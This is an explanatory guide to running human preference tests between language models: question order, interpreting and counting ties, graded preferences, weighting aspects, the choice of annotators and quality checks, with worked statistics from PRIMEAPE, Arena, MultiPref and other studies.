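Annotators who answer the overall question last have already thought about every aspect on the developer's list, so someone who would not otherwise have considered accuracy may give it a lot of weight. But annotators who answer the overall question first may pick aspect answers that justify the winner they have just named.

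Food researchers have disagreed about this for decades. Some found no clear difference between the two orders. But *Effect of Serving Plate Types and Color Cues on Liking*, a study of tortilla chips, cites others who found that asking whether attributes were "just about right" significantly changed how much people said they liked a product.

PRIMEAPE's form puts the overall question last, which makes sense if the aim is a carefully considered verdict. For the worked example it should probably come first, because users won't work through a checklist before deciding which model they like. However, this order keeps the aspects from influencing the overall judgement only on the first pair, because by the second, annotators know that questions on clarity and accuracy are coming. To avoid that influence on every pair, the developer has to collect all the overall judgements before showing anyone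 the aspect questions, or use separate groups of annotators for the two kinds of question. The order of the aspects can also affect the answers, so the developer should randomise it for each annotator.

### What a tie on an aspect can mean

Annotators call far more ties on some aspects than on others. In PRIMEAPE, which contains 2,205 pairs of responses to 243 instructions in seven languages, the share of ties depended heavily on both the question asked and the language.

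| Question | Ties, all pairs | Language with fewest ties | Language with most ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.6% | Hindi, 85.5% | French and Urdu, 99.0% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | Yoruba, 28.0% | Spanish, 98.8% |
| Relevance | 42.7% | French, 4.9% | Norwegian, 64.9% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | Hindi, 2.5% | French, 95.1% |
| Overall | 13.8% | Hindi, 2.0% | Urdu, 33.5% |

HUMAINE shows a similar contrast, with ties in 65% of judgements on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% of overall judgements. A high tie rate can mean that the models are equally good, that the prompts gave them no chance to differ, or that annotators couldn't see the difference.

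PRIMEAPE's safety ties arose mostly because the test gave the models few chances to differ on safety. The instructions included questions about how polar bears stay warm and how to sew on a button, which are hard to answer dangerously. The guidelines also required annotators to reject any pair in which a model refused to respond, which removed one of the main ways responses differ on safety. The result is therefore little evidence of which model would be safer if someone asked for help with a crime.

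Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models in HUMAINE may have become similar in safety, or that ordinary conversations don't reveal the differences. Nearly three-quarters of the conversations were requests for information. Their method of choosing pairs may also have increased the number of ties, because it favoured pairs whose results were hardest to predict, and closely matched models probably tie more often on every question.

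The truthfulness results in PRIMEAPE are harder to interpret. Annotators checked facts and rejected prompts that needed specialist knowledge or more than 15 minutes of checking. Many ties could therefore mean that both responses were correct. The lower tie rate in Yoruba might reflect more factual errors in a language on which models have had less training. But removing difficult questions also removed many of the cases in which only one model would have been right.

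Annotators also seem to have interpreted the question about naturalness differently. The French and Spanish responses came from the same five models and mostly the same translated instructions, yet annotators called ties for 95.1% of French pairs and 12.8% of Spanish ones. It seems unlikely that the models were almost equally natural in French and so different in Spanish. Perhaps the people judging French called a tie whenever both responses were fluent. There were 15 annotators for seven languages and only one judged each pair, so the data aren't enough to tell.

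A developer can plan for ties by including a separate "I am not sure" button, as PRIMEAPE's form does, to help distinguish people who see no difference from people who can't tell. The developer can also mark in advance which prompts call for checkable facts, and compare the tie rate on those prompts with the rate on the others.

An expert can check a random sample of the ties to find out what annotators missed. In the worked example, 360 of the 600 accuracy judgements were ties. Suppose an expert checks 60 of these and finds that B made a serious error in 20 of them while A made none, and that A and B were equally accurate in the other 40. A would then have been more accurate in about a third of all the ties, or 120. Counting these as judgements for A would change the net preference on accuracy from −0.10 to (90 − 150 − 120) / 600 = −0.30.

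Judgements that name a winner also need checking. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, a majority of consumers given two identical products still reported a preference. The developer can use the pairs it made to look for halo as placebo pairs for accuracy, because both responses in each pair contain the same facts. If annotators often call one of those responses more accurate, some of their other accuracy judgements probably also reflect a difference that doesn't exist.

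Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve model judges (language models that compare responses in place of people), all from 2025 or earlier, on PRIMEAPE. The judges called far fewer ties than the annotators did. The best one matched the human answers 68.8% of the time, while always giving the most common human answer for each question and language would have matched 66.0%.

### Combining the aspects into one result

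The developer in the worked example has to choose one model, and the aspects disagree. B's net preference is +0.20 on clarity and −0.10 on accuracy. One solution is to give each aspect a fixed weight. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has the rest, B's combined score is

0.20 × (1 − w) − 0.10 × w = 0.20 − 0.30w

This is positive when w is below two-thirds, so B wins if the developer considers accuracy less than twice as important as clarity.

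That threshold depends on how the developer counts ties. The preference margin δ, which excludes ties, is 0.125 for clarity and −0.125 for accuracy, so B would win only if accuracy had less than half the weight. If the expert's check had lowered the net preference on accuracy to −0.30, the threshold would be 40%. The developer should choose both the weights and the measure before seeing the results, because otherwise it can easily find a reasonable-looking combination that favours the model it already likes.

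The overall vote also combines aspects, but with unstated weights. The overall net preference was 0.10, which the formula gives when w is one-third. If only clarity and accuracy mattered, the annotators as a group voted as if clarity were twice as important as accuracy. A developer of a medical product would probably reject those weights, but would unknowingly accept them by relying on the overall vote alone.

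Weights also let a large advantage on one aspect offset any disadvantage on another. A developer that doesn't want this can set a minimum instead, for example by releasing B only if its net preference on accuracy is at least −0.05. B would fall below that minimum in the worked example, however clear its responses were.

A stricter alternative is to name a winner only if it is better on at least one aspect and no worse on any other. This rule needs no weights, but it leaves some comparisons undecided. In PRIMEAPE, annotators preferred one response on one aspect and the other response on another in 10.2% of pairs. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to 30,425 HUMAINE comparisons, using each participant's own answers on the four aspects. The rule produced a winner in 78% of them. Where participants had also named an overall winner, the rule's winner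 differed from theirs only 0.9% of the time.

Pan and colleagues then tried a compromise in which each aspect could have any weight from 20% to 40%, and a model won only if it led under every permitted set of weights. This settled another 2.5% of comparisons, where one model won three aspects and lost the fourth. The new verdicts differed from participants' overall choices 3.9% of the time, so the easy cases were already decided and the remaining ones depended more on what each person valued.

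Any person or model that combines judgements on separate aspects needs a written rule for doing so. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, responses that each had an advantage on some criterion. When instructed to name no winner in such cases, the model named none in 400 attempts. Without instructions for handling conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of 400 attempts, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it had made.

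The developer can also report each aspect separately, for example that B is clearer, A is more accurate and annotators prefer B overall. This is often the most useful result for readers with different needs, since the publisher of a children's encyclopaedia and a pharmacy would weigh clarity and accuracy differently. The developer still has to choose between A and B, but other people can see what it gave up in choosing.

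### Whose aspect judgements predict whose preference

HUMAINE participants' aspect answers matched their overall choices very closely, which might suggest that good aspect scores are enough to predict people's preferences. Pan and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair. They compared one annotator's overall verdict with the no-worse-on-any-aspect rule, applied first to that annotator's own aspect scores and then to the average of the other three annotators' scores.

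The comparison covers 2,707 judgements in which the annotator named an overall winner and both versions of the rule produced one. The rule's winner differed from the annotator's in 16 judgements (0.6%) when the rule used the annotator's own scores, and in 780 (28.8%) when it used the other annotators' averages.

Disagreement was higher because the scores came from someone else, not because they were averaged. The average of three people's scores can describe an opinion that none of them holds, but when Pan and colleagues used the scores of just one other annotator, on 2,175 judgements, disagreement was still 29.4 percentage points higher than with the annotator's own scores.

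Some of the 28.8% is ordinary disagreement between people. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts who judged the same MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, which probably includes cases where only one called a tie. The 0.6% may make aspect scores look more informative than they are, because the same person gave the aspect scores and the overall verdict. A halo effect would make the two agree even if the aspects had played no part in the choice.

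Average aspect scores describe well what a group of annotators thinks of two models, but they don't reliably predict what a particular person will choose. Collecting more judgements won't change that, because a more precise average still combines different opinions. A developer that wants to know which aspects matter to people should keep each annotator's answers together and compare them before averaging. If it wants to know whether B is accurate, it should prefer accuracy judgements from people who haven't also said which response they like.

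The result can also depend on whether the developer first averages each aspect across judgements or first combines the aspects within each judgement. The order makes no difference if everyone's aspects get the same fixed weights, but it makes a large difference under the no-worse-on-any-aspect rule. In the worked example, applying the rule to the averages gives no winner, because B leads on clarity and A on accuracy. Applying it to each judgement in the table of clarity and accuracy gives 260 wins for B and 200 for A, with 140 undecided. Most annotators saw no conflict between the two aspects in the pair they judged, and the conflict appears only when the developer adds their answers together.

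## Allowing ties and grading the strength of a preference

The annotators in the worked example recorded 120 ties on the overall question and 360 on accuracy. These counts depend on which answer buttons the annotators were offered, as well as on the models. Without a tie button, every annotator would have had to name a winner. With a "both are bad" button, some annotators who named a winner might have rejected both responses instead.

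### Answer formats

| Format | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between A and B | A direction for every pair, even when the preference is weak | Whether the annotator had any preference at all |
| A, B or tie | How often annotators have no preference | Weak preferences among people who call a tie, and whether tied responses were any good |
| A, B, both good or both bad | Whether tied responses were acceptable | Which of two bad responses was less bad |
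| Any of these plus "cannot judge" | Lack of knowledge, separately from lack of preference | Answers from people who could have worked it out with more effort |
| Much better, slightly better or tie | How large the difference seemed | Comparability, because people disagree about what "much" means |

Arena voters can choose A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", so a voter who finds both responses poor but one slightly better must either pick that one or reject both. How voters make this choice seems to change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed the same. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month while the share of ties hardly moved, so the extra rejections replaced votes that named a winner.

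The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, and it remained after they adjusted for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. People's standards probably rose as they got used to better models. Most of the votes came from 2024, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend that year.

A developer who repeats a test after a year can therefore trust a change in the win rate more than a change in the "both are bad" rate. The developer can also include some of the old pairs in the new test to measure how much annotators' standards have changed. Chen and colleagues tried a similar correction, using other pairs of unchanged models as the reference, and reduced average drift from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

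A "both are bad" vote also needs its own scoring rule. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a recoded version of Arena votes, gives a model 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss or a "both are bad" vote. Suppose 40 of the 120 overall ties in the worked example meant that both responses were bad. The other 80 ties would add 40 points to each model's total, so B would score (270 + 40) / 600 = 51.7% and A (210 + 40) / 600 = 41.7%. B's lead would still be ten percentage points, the same as its net preference, but both scores would be lower than if every tie earned half a point.

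### Telling annotators when a difference is too small to count

Two annotators can have the same impression of a pair and still record different answers. One may call a tie only when the responses are practically identical, while the other does so whenever both are adequate. In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, some specialists never called a tie and others did so in up to 25.7% of their comparisons. If the developer drops ties and each annotator judges 30 pairs, one who never calls a tie contributes 30 judgements, while one who calls ties 25.7% of the time contributes about 22.

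Clear instructions can reduce these differences. For the overall question, the developer could label the buttons like this:

| Button | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A or B | I would rather have received this response, even if it is only slightly better. |
| Both good | Both would do, and I don't mind which one I get. |
| Both bad | Neither would do, and I don't mind which one I get. |
| Cannot judge | I don't understand the subject well enough to say. |

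The instructions could add: "Ignore a difference, such as a synonym or the order of two examples, unless it makes one response more useful to you. The two responses will sometimes be equally good, so use the tie buttons whenever they fit." A suitable rule for accuracy would be: "Call a tie if neither response contains an error that could mislead the user, or if their errors are equally serious."

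Counting even a slight preference sets a low threshold for the overall question. A developer for whom switching models is expensive may want a higher threshold, with wording such as "Choose a response only if you would bother to switch assistants to get it." That wording will produce more ties, so the results of the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Placebo pairs

Food researchers call the tie button the "no preference" option and have studied it by serving people two samples of the same product. According to Christensen, Ennis and colleagues in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, it is well established that a sizeable proportion of people report a preference between such samples. Compusense's *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015) notes that companies increasingly offer the option in tests that support advertising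 claims, but that relatively few consumers use it even when the samples are identical.

One explanation is that a person asked to compare two things assumes there must be a difference to find. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe two uses of placebo pairs, in which both items are identical. Researchers can compare answers on the real and placebo pairs, or they can remove people who avoid the "no preference" option. According to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, this removal often leaves only 20–35% of the sample. That study used unusual instructions and questions to reverse the pressure to state a preference, and kept 80–90%. This is good evidence that wording can change how people use the "no preference" option, at least for food.

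Text needs a different placebo, because annotators would immediately notice two identical responses. The developer can have model A answer each prompt twice and include some of these pairs in the test. Suppose annotators call ties on 22% of these pairs and on 20% of the pairs comparing A with B. Because they pick a winner about as often when A wrote both responses, the 480 decisive judgements in the trial would not by themselves be evidence that the models differ. The developer would have to rely on B's lead within those judgements.

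If annotators instead called ties on half of the A-against-A pairs, they would be noticing something different about B, even if A and B had won equally often, since people can see a difference and disagree about whether it is an improvement. However, two responses from the same model can differ in quality, unlike two cups from the same carton, so the placebo rate includes real preferences between individual responses as well as imagined ones.

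### Whether to force a choice

The main argument for forced choice is that weak preferences carry information. An annotator who can't explain why B seems better may still be right more often than chance, and a tie button lets them skip the decision. Zhao and colleagues found that specialists who called more ties agreed less with the consensus of their panel, and suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. The lower agreement could also be partly statistical. A specialist who names fewer winners gives researchers less information for working out that specialist's ranking, so the ranking will be noisier even if their judgement is just as good.

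Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, also recommend forced choice. They simulated 10,000 experiments on items one unit of quality apart, where one unit means that 75% of people prefer the better item. The simulated observers reported no preference when the difference they perceived was below a threshold, which averaged 0.7 units and varied at random. The analysis then counted each tie as half a vote for each item. Compared with forced choice, the tie option produced narrower confidence intervals, but the estimated distances between items were always too small. This bias cancelled out the gain in precision.

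The simulation assumes that observers perceive a difference even when they report none, so forcing them to choose will recover some information. The bias also matters less if the only question is which of two models is ahead, because splitting ties evenly shrinks the lead without reversing it. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk say a statistical model of ties could remove the bias, but fitting one would require people's answers to identical pairs.

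Evidence from model judges is even harder to apply to people. In *GenArena* (2026), a model judge compared generated images. On pairs where human annotators had picked a winner, it agreed with them 54.9% of the time when it could call a tie and 83.9% of the time when it couldn't. But any tie on these pairs counts as a mistake, so removing the tie option was very unlikely to lower the score. Model judges can also err in the other direction, as the ones tested on PRIMEAPE did.

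One reason to allow ties is that some annotators have no preference. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on product testing, points out that people who can't tell two products apart choose by chance, which biases the results. Forced choice also hides how many such people there are. If 10% of annotators prefer B and the other 90% choose at random, B wins 55% of the time. The result is the same if every annotator leans slightly towards B and chooses it 55% of the time. A developer would probably be more willing to replace A in the second case, but can't tell from the win rate which case it is.

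### What ties depend on

Published tie rates vary widely. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly 30–40% of votes were draws in three Chatbot Arena datasets, covering text, search and images. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% for pairs of models on the same site.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each counts as a tie. Of the 1.8 million blind votes that Chen and colleagues started from, 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad", for a total of 35.7%. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports a similar total of about 32% for single-turn search conversations, with "both are bad" making up more than a third of that. Tang and colleagues' figure fits these totals. Lee describes ties as judgements in which annotators saw no clear winner, which suggests that the 11.4% leaves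 out "both are bad".

Lee also includes only pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgements, and many of these were lopsided. The median preference margin in the main analysis was 0.321, so the stronger model typically won about 82% of decisive judgements, compared with an average of 67% in Chen and colleagues' data. Lopsided pairs tie less often, and the median tie rate rose to 21.1% when Lee looked only at pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less.

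Who votes may also matter. *RSI Arena* collected votes online and at a research conference in 2026, using the same four options. Of the 1,291 votes that passed its checks, 12% were ties and 10% were "both are bad".

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a draw is evidence that two models are similarly good. Some rating systems update the scores after every vote, and a draw moves the two models' scores closer together. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicted each result from the current scores, and then updated them. When they skipped the update after draws, predictions improved by a relative 0.5–3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though draws still counted among the results to predict. Skipping the update after the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference. For Bradley–Terry scores on the search data, for example, accuracy rose only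 from 46.3% to 47.3% when draws were skipped.

A language model then labeled 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If both models correctly name the capital of Peru, for example, there is little reason to prefer one answer. The gap between the models' scores hardly affected the chance of a draw.

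Lee found the opposite on this last point, with a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and its margin. Combining the two kinds of draw may explain some of the disagreement, because voters can reject both responses whether the models are closely matched or very unequal. The range of margins in Lee's data may also contribute.

The similarity of the models also affects how often voters declare a tie. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties of either kind, compared with 35% between unrelated models. But when voters chose a winner between two versions, they favoured the better one more strongly than the models' overall scores predicted. For example, the scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. A developer comparing a model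 with its replacement should therefore expect many ties, and shouldn't take them as proof that the remaining preferences are weak.

Before running the test, the developer can estimate how many prompts are very easy or have a single correct answer. If half the prompts are of this kind, they may be the main reason for a high tie rate. Removing them would make the test more decisive but less representative.

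### Four ways to count the ties

The developer has to decide how to count the ties. On the overall question, B won 270 judgements, A won 210 and 120 were ties. Dropping the ties gives B 56.25%, and counting each as half a win gives B 55%. Quirk's, a market-research magazine, describes another option, which is to share out the ties in proportion to the stated preferences. B would get 67.5 of the 120 ties and finish with 337.5/600, which is again 56.25%. Sharing out the ties this way adds no information, but it makes the result appear to rest on 600 decisive judgements when there were only 480.

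The other two treatments extend the Bradley–Terry model so that it gives a probability for ties. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out both. In Davidson's model from 1970, A has strength a, B has strength b, and a parameter ν controls how common ties are:

P(B wins) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

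The denominators are the same, so dividing the first line by the second gives b/a, which in the trial is 270/210 = 1.286. Ties therefore have no effect on the estimated ratio between two models, and B's share of decisive judgements remains 56.25%. Dividing the number of ties by the square root of the product of the two win counts leaves only ν, so ν = 120 / √(270 × 210) = 0.504.

Rao and Kupper's model from 1967 treats a tie as a difference too small to notice. An annotator's impression of how much better B is varies from one judgement to the next, and the annotator names a winner only when the difference is larger than a threshold. With θ for the threshold parameter, which is 1 if annotators never call ties:

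P(B wins) = b / (b + θa)

P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(tie) = ab(θ² − 1) / ((b + θa)(a + θb))

Let r be b/a. B won 45% of all judgements, so r/(r + θ) = 0.45 and r/θ = 0.45/0.55 = 0.818. A won 35%, so 1/(1 + θr) = 0.35 and θr = 0.65/0.35 = 1.857. Multiplying the two results gives r² = 1.519 and r = 1.233. Dividing the second by the first gives θ² = 2.270 and θ = 1.507.

Both models fit the trial's three counts exactly, since each has two adjustable parameters. But they predict different results without a tie button. Davidson's model assumes that removing one option leaves the odds between the others unchanged, so the undecided annotators would split between the two outputs in the same ratio as the other annotators. In Rao and Kupper's model, removing the button means setting θ to 1, which makes B's share r/(1 + r).

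| Treatment | Strength of B relative to A | B's share without a tie button | Of the 120 ties, number going to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wins | 1.222 | 55.0% | 60 |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.233 | 55.2% | 61 |
| Davidson | 1.286 | 56.25% | 67 or 68 |

The half-win figures in the table are based on the assumption that undecided annotators would choose at random. Dropping the ties gives the same strength ratio as Davidson's model, without predicting what undecided annotators would do.

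Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's also differ when there are more than two competitors. If annotators used the tie button in the same way for a pair in which one language model wins 90% of decisive judgements, Davidson's model would predict ties in 13% of all judgements and Rao and Kupper's in 9%. Neither fits Arena's votes well with a single tie parameter for every pair. Ameli and colleagues found errors above 10% in the predicted ties, and reduced them about a hundredfold by adding parameters that let the tie rate vary between pairs.

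The treatment of ties can also affect conclusions about related models. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model were more one-sided than the versions' Bradley–Terry scores predict, however ties were treated. By their estimates, a predicted win rate of 70% should become 76% if the analysis drops ties, but only about 73% if it counts them as half-wins. Readers of a leaderboard may not notice which treatment it uses.

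For a test of two language models, the simplest solution is to leave ties out of the win rate and report the tie rate beside it. Davidson's model is useful when the test compares several language models, or when the developer wants to estimate their strengths and tie rates together.

### Whether ties make a test more expensive

Lee drops ties and argues that including them "can only reduce the effective information per judgment". The supporting calculation uses Arena data and an approximate formula in which the number of judgements needed grows with 1/δ². For a relatively close pair (at the tenth percentile), counting ties as half-wins lowered the margin from 0.133 to 0.105 and raised the number of judgements needed from 186 to 300. Counting every tie against one of the models raised it to 385, but that treatment is arbitrary. In the worked example, it would make B's win rate 45% or 65%,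 depending on which model the ties counted against.

The apparent disadvantage of half-wins disappears once the calculation allows for their lower variance. Suppose the developer wants a 90% chance of detecting B's lead at the usual 5% significance level. Lee's formula is then n = 2.63/δ². With ties dropped, δ is 0.0625 and the test needs 673 decisive judgements. Only 80% of judgements in the trial are decisive, so the developer has to collect about 840 in all.

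With half-wins, the margin is 0.05 and the formula gives 1,052. This is too high because the formula assumes that every judgement scores 0 or 1, which gives a variance of 0.25 when the models are equal. A tie scores 0.5, so it doesn't add to the spread around an even result, and the variance is only 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Adjusting for this gives 1,052 × 0.20/0.25, or about 840 again.

The same cancellation happens at any tie rate. If a share d of judgements is decisive, counting ties as half-wins multiplies both the margin and the variance by d. The required number of judgements depends on the variance divided by the squared margin, so it increases by a factor of 1/d, the same as when the developer drops ties and replaces them. Lee is right that ties don't help to show which model is ahead, but counting them requires no more judgements than dropping them. Both calculations assume that judgements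 are independent, which is optimistic when each annotator judges 30 pairs.

A high tie rate makes a test more expensive. In the trial, clarity and accuracy both had margins of 0.125, in opposite directions, and each would need about 168 decisive judgements. That means collecting about 210 judgements for clarity, with 20% ties, and about 420 for accuracy, with 60% ties.

Forced choice might therefore seem cheaper, since every judgement is decisive. Whether it is depends on what the undecided annotators would do:

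| If the 120 undecided judgements went | B's share | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to B, as by chance | 55.0% | about 1,050 |
| 61 to B, as in Rao and Kupper's model | 55.2% | about 970 |
| 67 or 68 to B, as in Davidson's model | 56.25% | about 670 |

With a tie button, the developer needs about 840 judgements. Forced choice reduces that number only if at least 64 of the 120 undecided judgements would go to B. In this table, it saves at most a fifth of the judgements, and it adds a quarter if undecided annotators choose at random.

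The developer could try to settle this by asking annotators who call a tie which response they would pick if they had to. But telling a rate of 64 in 120 from an even split would take thousands of ties, and annotators may stop calling ties once they learn that each one brings another question. The share of people with no preference is worth knowing when deciding whether to replace a working model, and that is a better reason to include the tie button than needing fewer judgements.

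### Grading the strength of a preference

On a graded scale, the judge records how much better the winner is. Chiang and colleagues included such a scale in their instructions for a model judge, with answers from "significantly better" through "slightly better" to "relatively the same". Graded answers can show whether one model wins often by small margins while the other wins less often by large ones.

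Suppose the overall judgements in the worked example divide like this.

| | Much better | Slightly better | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wins | 60 | 210 | 270 |
| A wins | 100 | 110 | 210 |

B wins more often, but most of its wins are slight, and A has more of the strong ones. Perhaps B is usually a little clearer and sometimes badly wrong. If a strong preference counts twice as much as a slight one, B leads by 330 points to 310. If it counts three times as much, A leads by 410 to 390. The two are level when it counts two and a half times as much, and the judgements don't show which weight is right.

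Graded answers also bring back the differing standards that comparisons were meant to avoid, because one annotator's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". An annotator who often chooses "much better" would have more influence on a weighted total than one who rarely does, even if both see the same differences between the outputs.

The developer can avoid some of this by defining the strong answer through its consequences, for example, "The other response would have misled me or left me unable to do what I wanted." The developer can also decide in advance to merge the two strengths for the main result and use the strong answers to choose which pairs to read. In this example, reading the 100 pairs in which A was judged much better may reveal serious errors by B.

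## Choosing, training and checking annotators

The 20 annotators in the worked example could be users of the developer's product, crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) or experts in the subjects of the prompts. The best choice depends on what the developer wants to find out.

### Users, crowdworkers or experts

If the question is which model users will prefer, the annotators should be users or people like them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a test of this kind, run when a company had to choose between two programs for blocking unsuitable questions to a chatbot. The programs disagreed on about 1,000 of 7,795 test questions, so the researchers asked 80 people about 50 of those. They recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, and used its filters for age, education, country and fluency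 in English to match the chatbot's users. Matching annotators to users in this way requires the developer to know who its users are.

Crowdworkers are quick to recruit, but the quality of their data depends on the platform. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compares 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Platforms with their own panels supplied better data than marketplaces, and cost less once the researchers counted only data of acceptable quality. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, so it had an interest in how the platforms compared.

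Experts are the natural choice for judging accuracy because they are more likely to notice a wrong dose or a false date. But their overall preference is a poor substitute for the users' preference, since a doctor may like a precise answer that most patients couldn't follow. In the worked example, the developer could ask people like its users about clarity and overall preference, and a few experts about accuracy.

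### How much the choice changes the result

In *Whose Gold?*, Anik Jha measured how much the choice of annotators matters in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. A pool has no clear verdict when its two members disagree, so Jha's main comparison uses only the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two pools gave different answers on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, an older dataset in which the benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged the same responses, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5% on 246 similar cases.

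Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because pairs with unanimous verdicts are probably easier to judge. Counting every split pool as a tie lowers the figure to 2.5%, but only because the same 265 or so reversals are then divided by all 10,461 pairs. A more serious problem is that MultiPref has only two people from each pool per pair, so the data can't be used to measure how often two teams of crowdworkers would have contradicted each other. Some of the 9.2% would probably occur even if experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences.

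Both pools still put the six models in the same order, in MultiPref and in MT-Bench. Replacing MultiPref's experts with crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the two closest models, which were 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha resampled the pairs, the order changed in 28% of the resamples.

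To estimate what would happen in a longer ranking, Jha spreads ten models evenly over the same range of win rates, which leaves 2.2 points between neighbours. If the changes follow a normal distribution, each neighbouring pair has about a 20% chance of swapping. There are nine pairs, so the chance that none swaps is about 0.8⁹ = 0.13, and the chance that at least one does is about 0.87. Jha's figure, calculated without rounding, is 0.86. With twenty models, the chance rises to 0.9997.

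The calculation assumes that the models' changes are independent, roughly normal and as large as those in MultiPref. Six models are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and part of the 1.9 points is sampling noise that would also appear between two panels from the same pool. The true effect of the pool may therefore be smaller. But models on real leaderboards are bunched more tightly than if they were evenly spaced, which makes swaps more likely.

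The risk is lower when the two models' win rates are further apart. In the worked example, B's win rate is 55% with ties counted as half-wins, so a new pool of annotators would have to lower it by more than five points to put A ahead. That is nearly twice the largest change in MultiPref, although the win rate for a single pair of models could change more than a model's average over several opponents.

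The choice of annotators matters more to people who use the individual judgements. Jha tested three model judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. How often a model judge agrees with humans therefore depends partly on which humans the researchers hired.

### Guidelines, practice and pay

The written guidelines should give the exact questions, explain each button and include a few examples, but they shouldn't try to define good taste. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

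Annotators should then judge some practice pairs and get feedback. The developer should correct only clear mistakes, such as missing an error that the developer planted in one response. For the overall preference question, the developer can check that annotators understand the tie buttons, but telling them which response they should have preferred would train them to repeat the developer's own preferences.

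A pilot with perhaps five people and ten pairs will show where the instructions are unclear. The developer can ask the five to explain their disagreements. The wording needs revising if two people understood "accuracy" differently, but not if one simply wanted a shorter answer.

The pilot also shows how long the work takes. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, which paid $12 an hour, participants averaged 79 seconds per pair of written responses. At that speed, 30 pairs take about 40 minutes. At PRIMEAPE's 12 minutes per pair, which included writing explanations, they would take six hours. The worked example will probably take between these two times because annotators have to check facts, so it's best to split the work into several sessions. Paying by the hour is safer than paying by the pair, which rewards people for skipping the checks.

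### Checking the work

| Check | What it can catch | Honest annotators it can punish |
|---|---|---|
| A pair with a known answer | People who aren't reading | Very few, if one response is nonsense |
| The same pair again | Random clicking | People who find the responses almost equal |
| The same pair with the sides swapped | Always choosing one side | People who find the responses almost equal |
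| A minimum time | Clicking without reading | Fast readers, if the minimum is too high |
| A maximum time | People who leave the task | People who check facts carefully |
| Agreement with the majority | Random or hostile answers | People with unusual tastes |

Pairs with a known answer are the safest way to check annotators. Broukhim and colleagues paired a sensible response with an obviously nonsensical one, and 9% of participants who read the responses and 13% of those who heard them preferred the nonsense. If everyone who failed was guessing, about as many other guessers passed, since a random choice has a 50% chance of being correct. A test therefore needs several of these pairs. The correct answer has to be obvious, because a pair in which the developer just thinks one response is better written will exclude people who disagree with the developer.

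Repeated pairs are less reliable for judging individuals. Suppose careful annotators repeat their own answer 80% of the time, random clickers choose among A, B and tie, and everyone sees four pairs twice. Excluding anyone who repeats their answer on fewer than three of the four pairs would remove 89% of the random clickers, but also 18% of the careful annotators.

The minimum time per pair should be too short for anyone to read both responses. Broukhim and colleagues found that participants got faster as they went on, but their ratings didn't drift. This suggests practice rather than declining effort, so an annotator who is quick on the last ten pairs isn't necessarily careless.

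Excluding people who disagree with the majority is the worst of these checks for questions of taste. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, had four committed computer science students rate responses to open-ended questions with no time limit. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement, so a filter based on agreement would have rejected conscientious people.

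One suggested way to check annotators is to compare how each ranks the models overall, since people agree more about models than about single responses. With only two models, however, screening annotators this way would remove those who prefer the less popular one.

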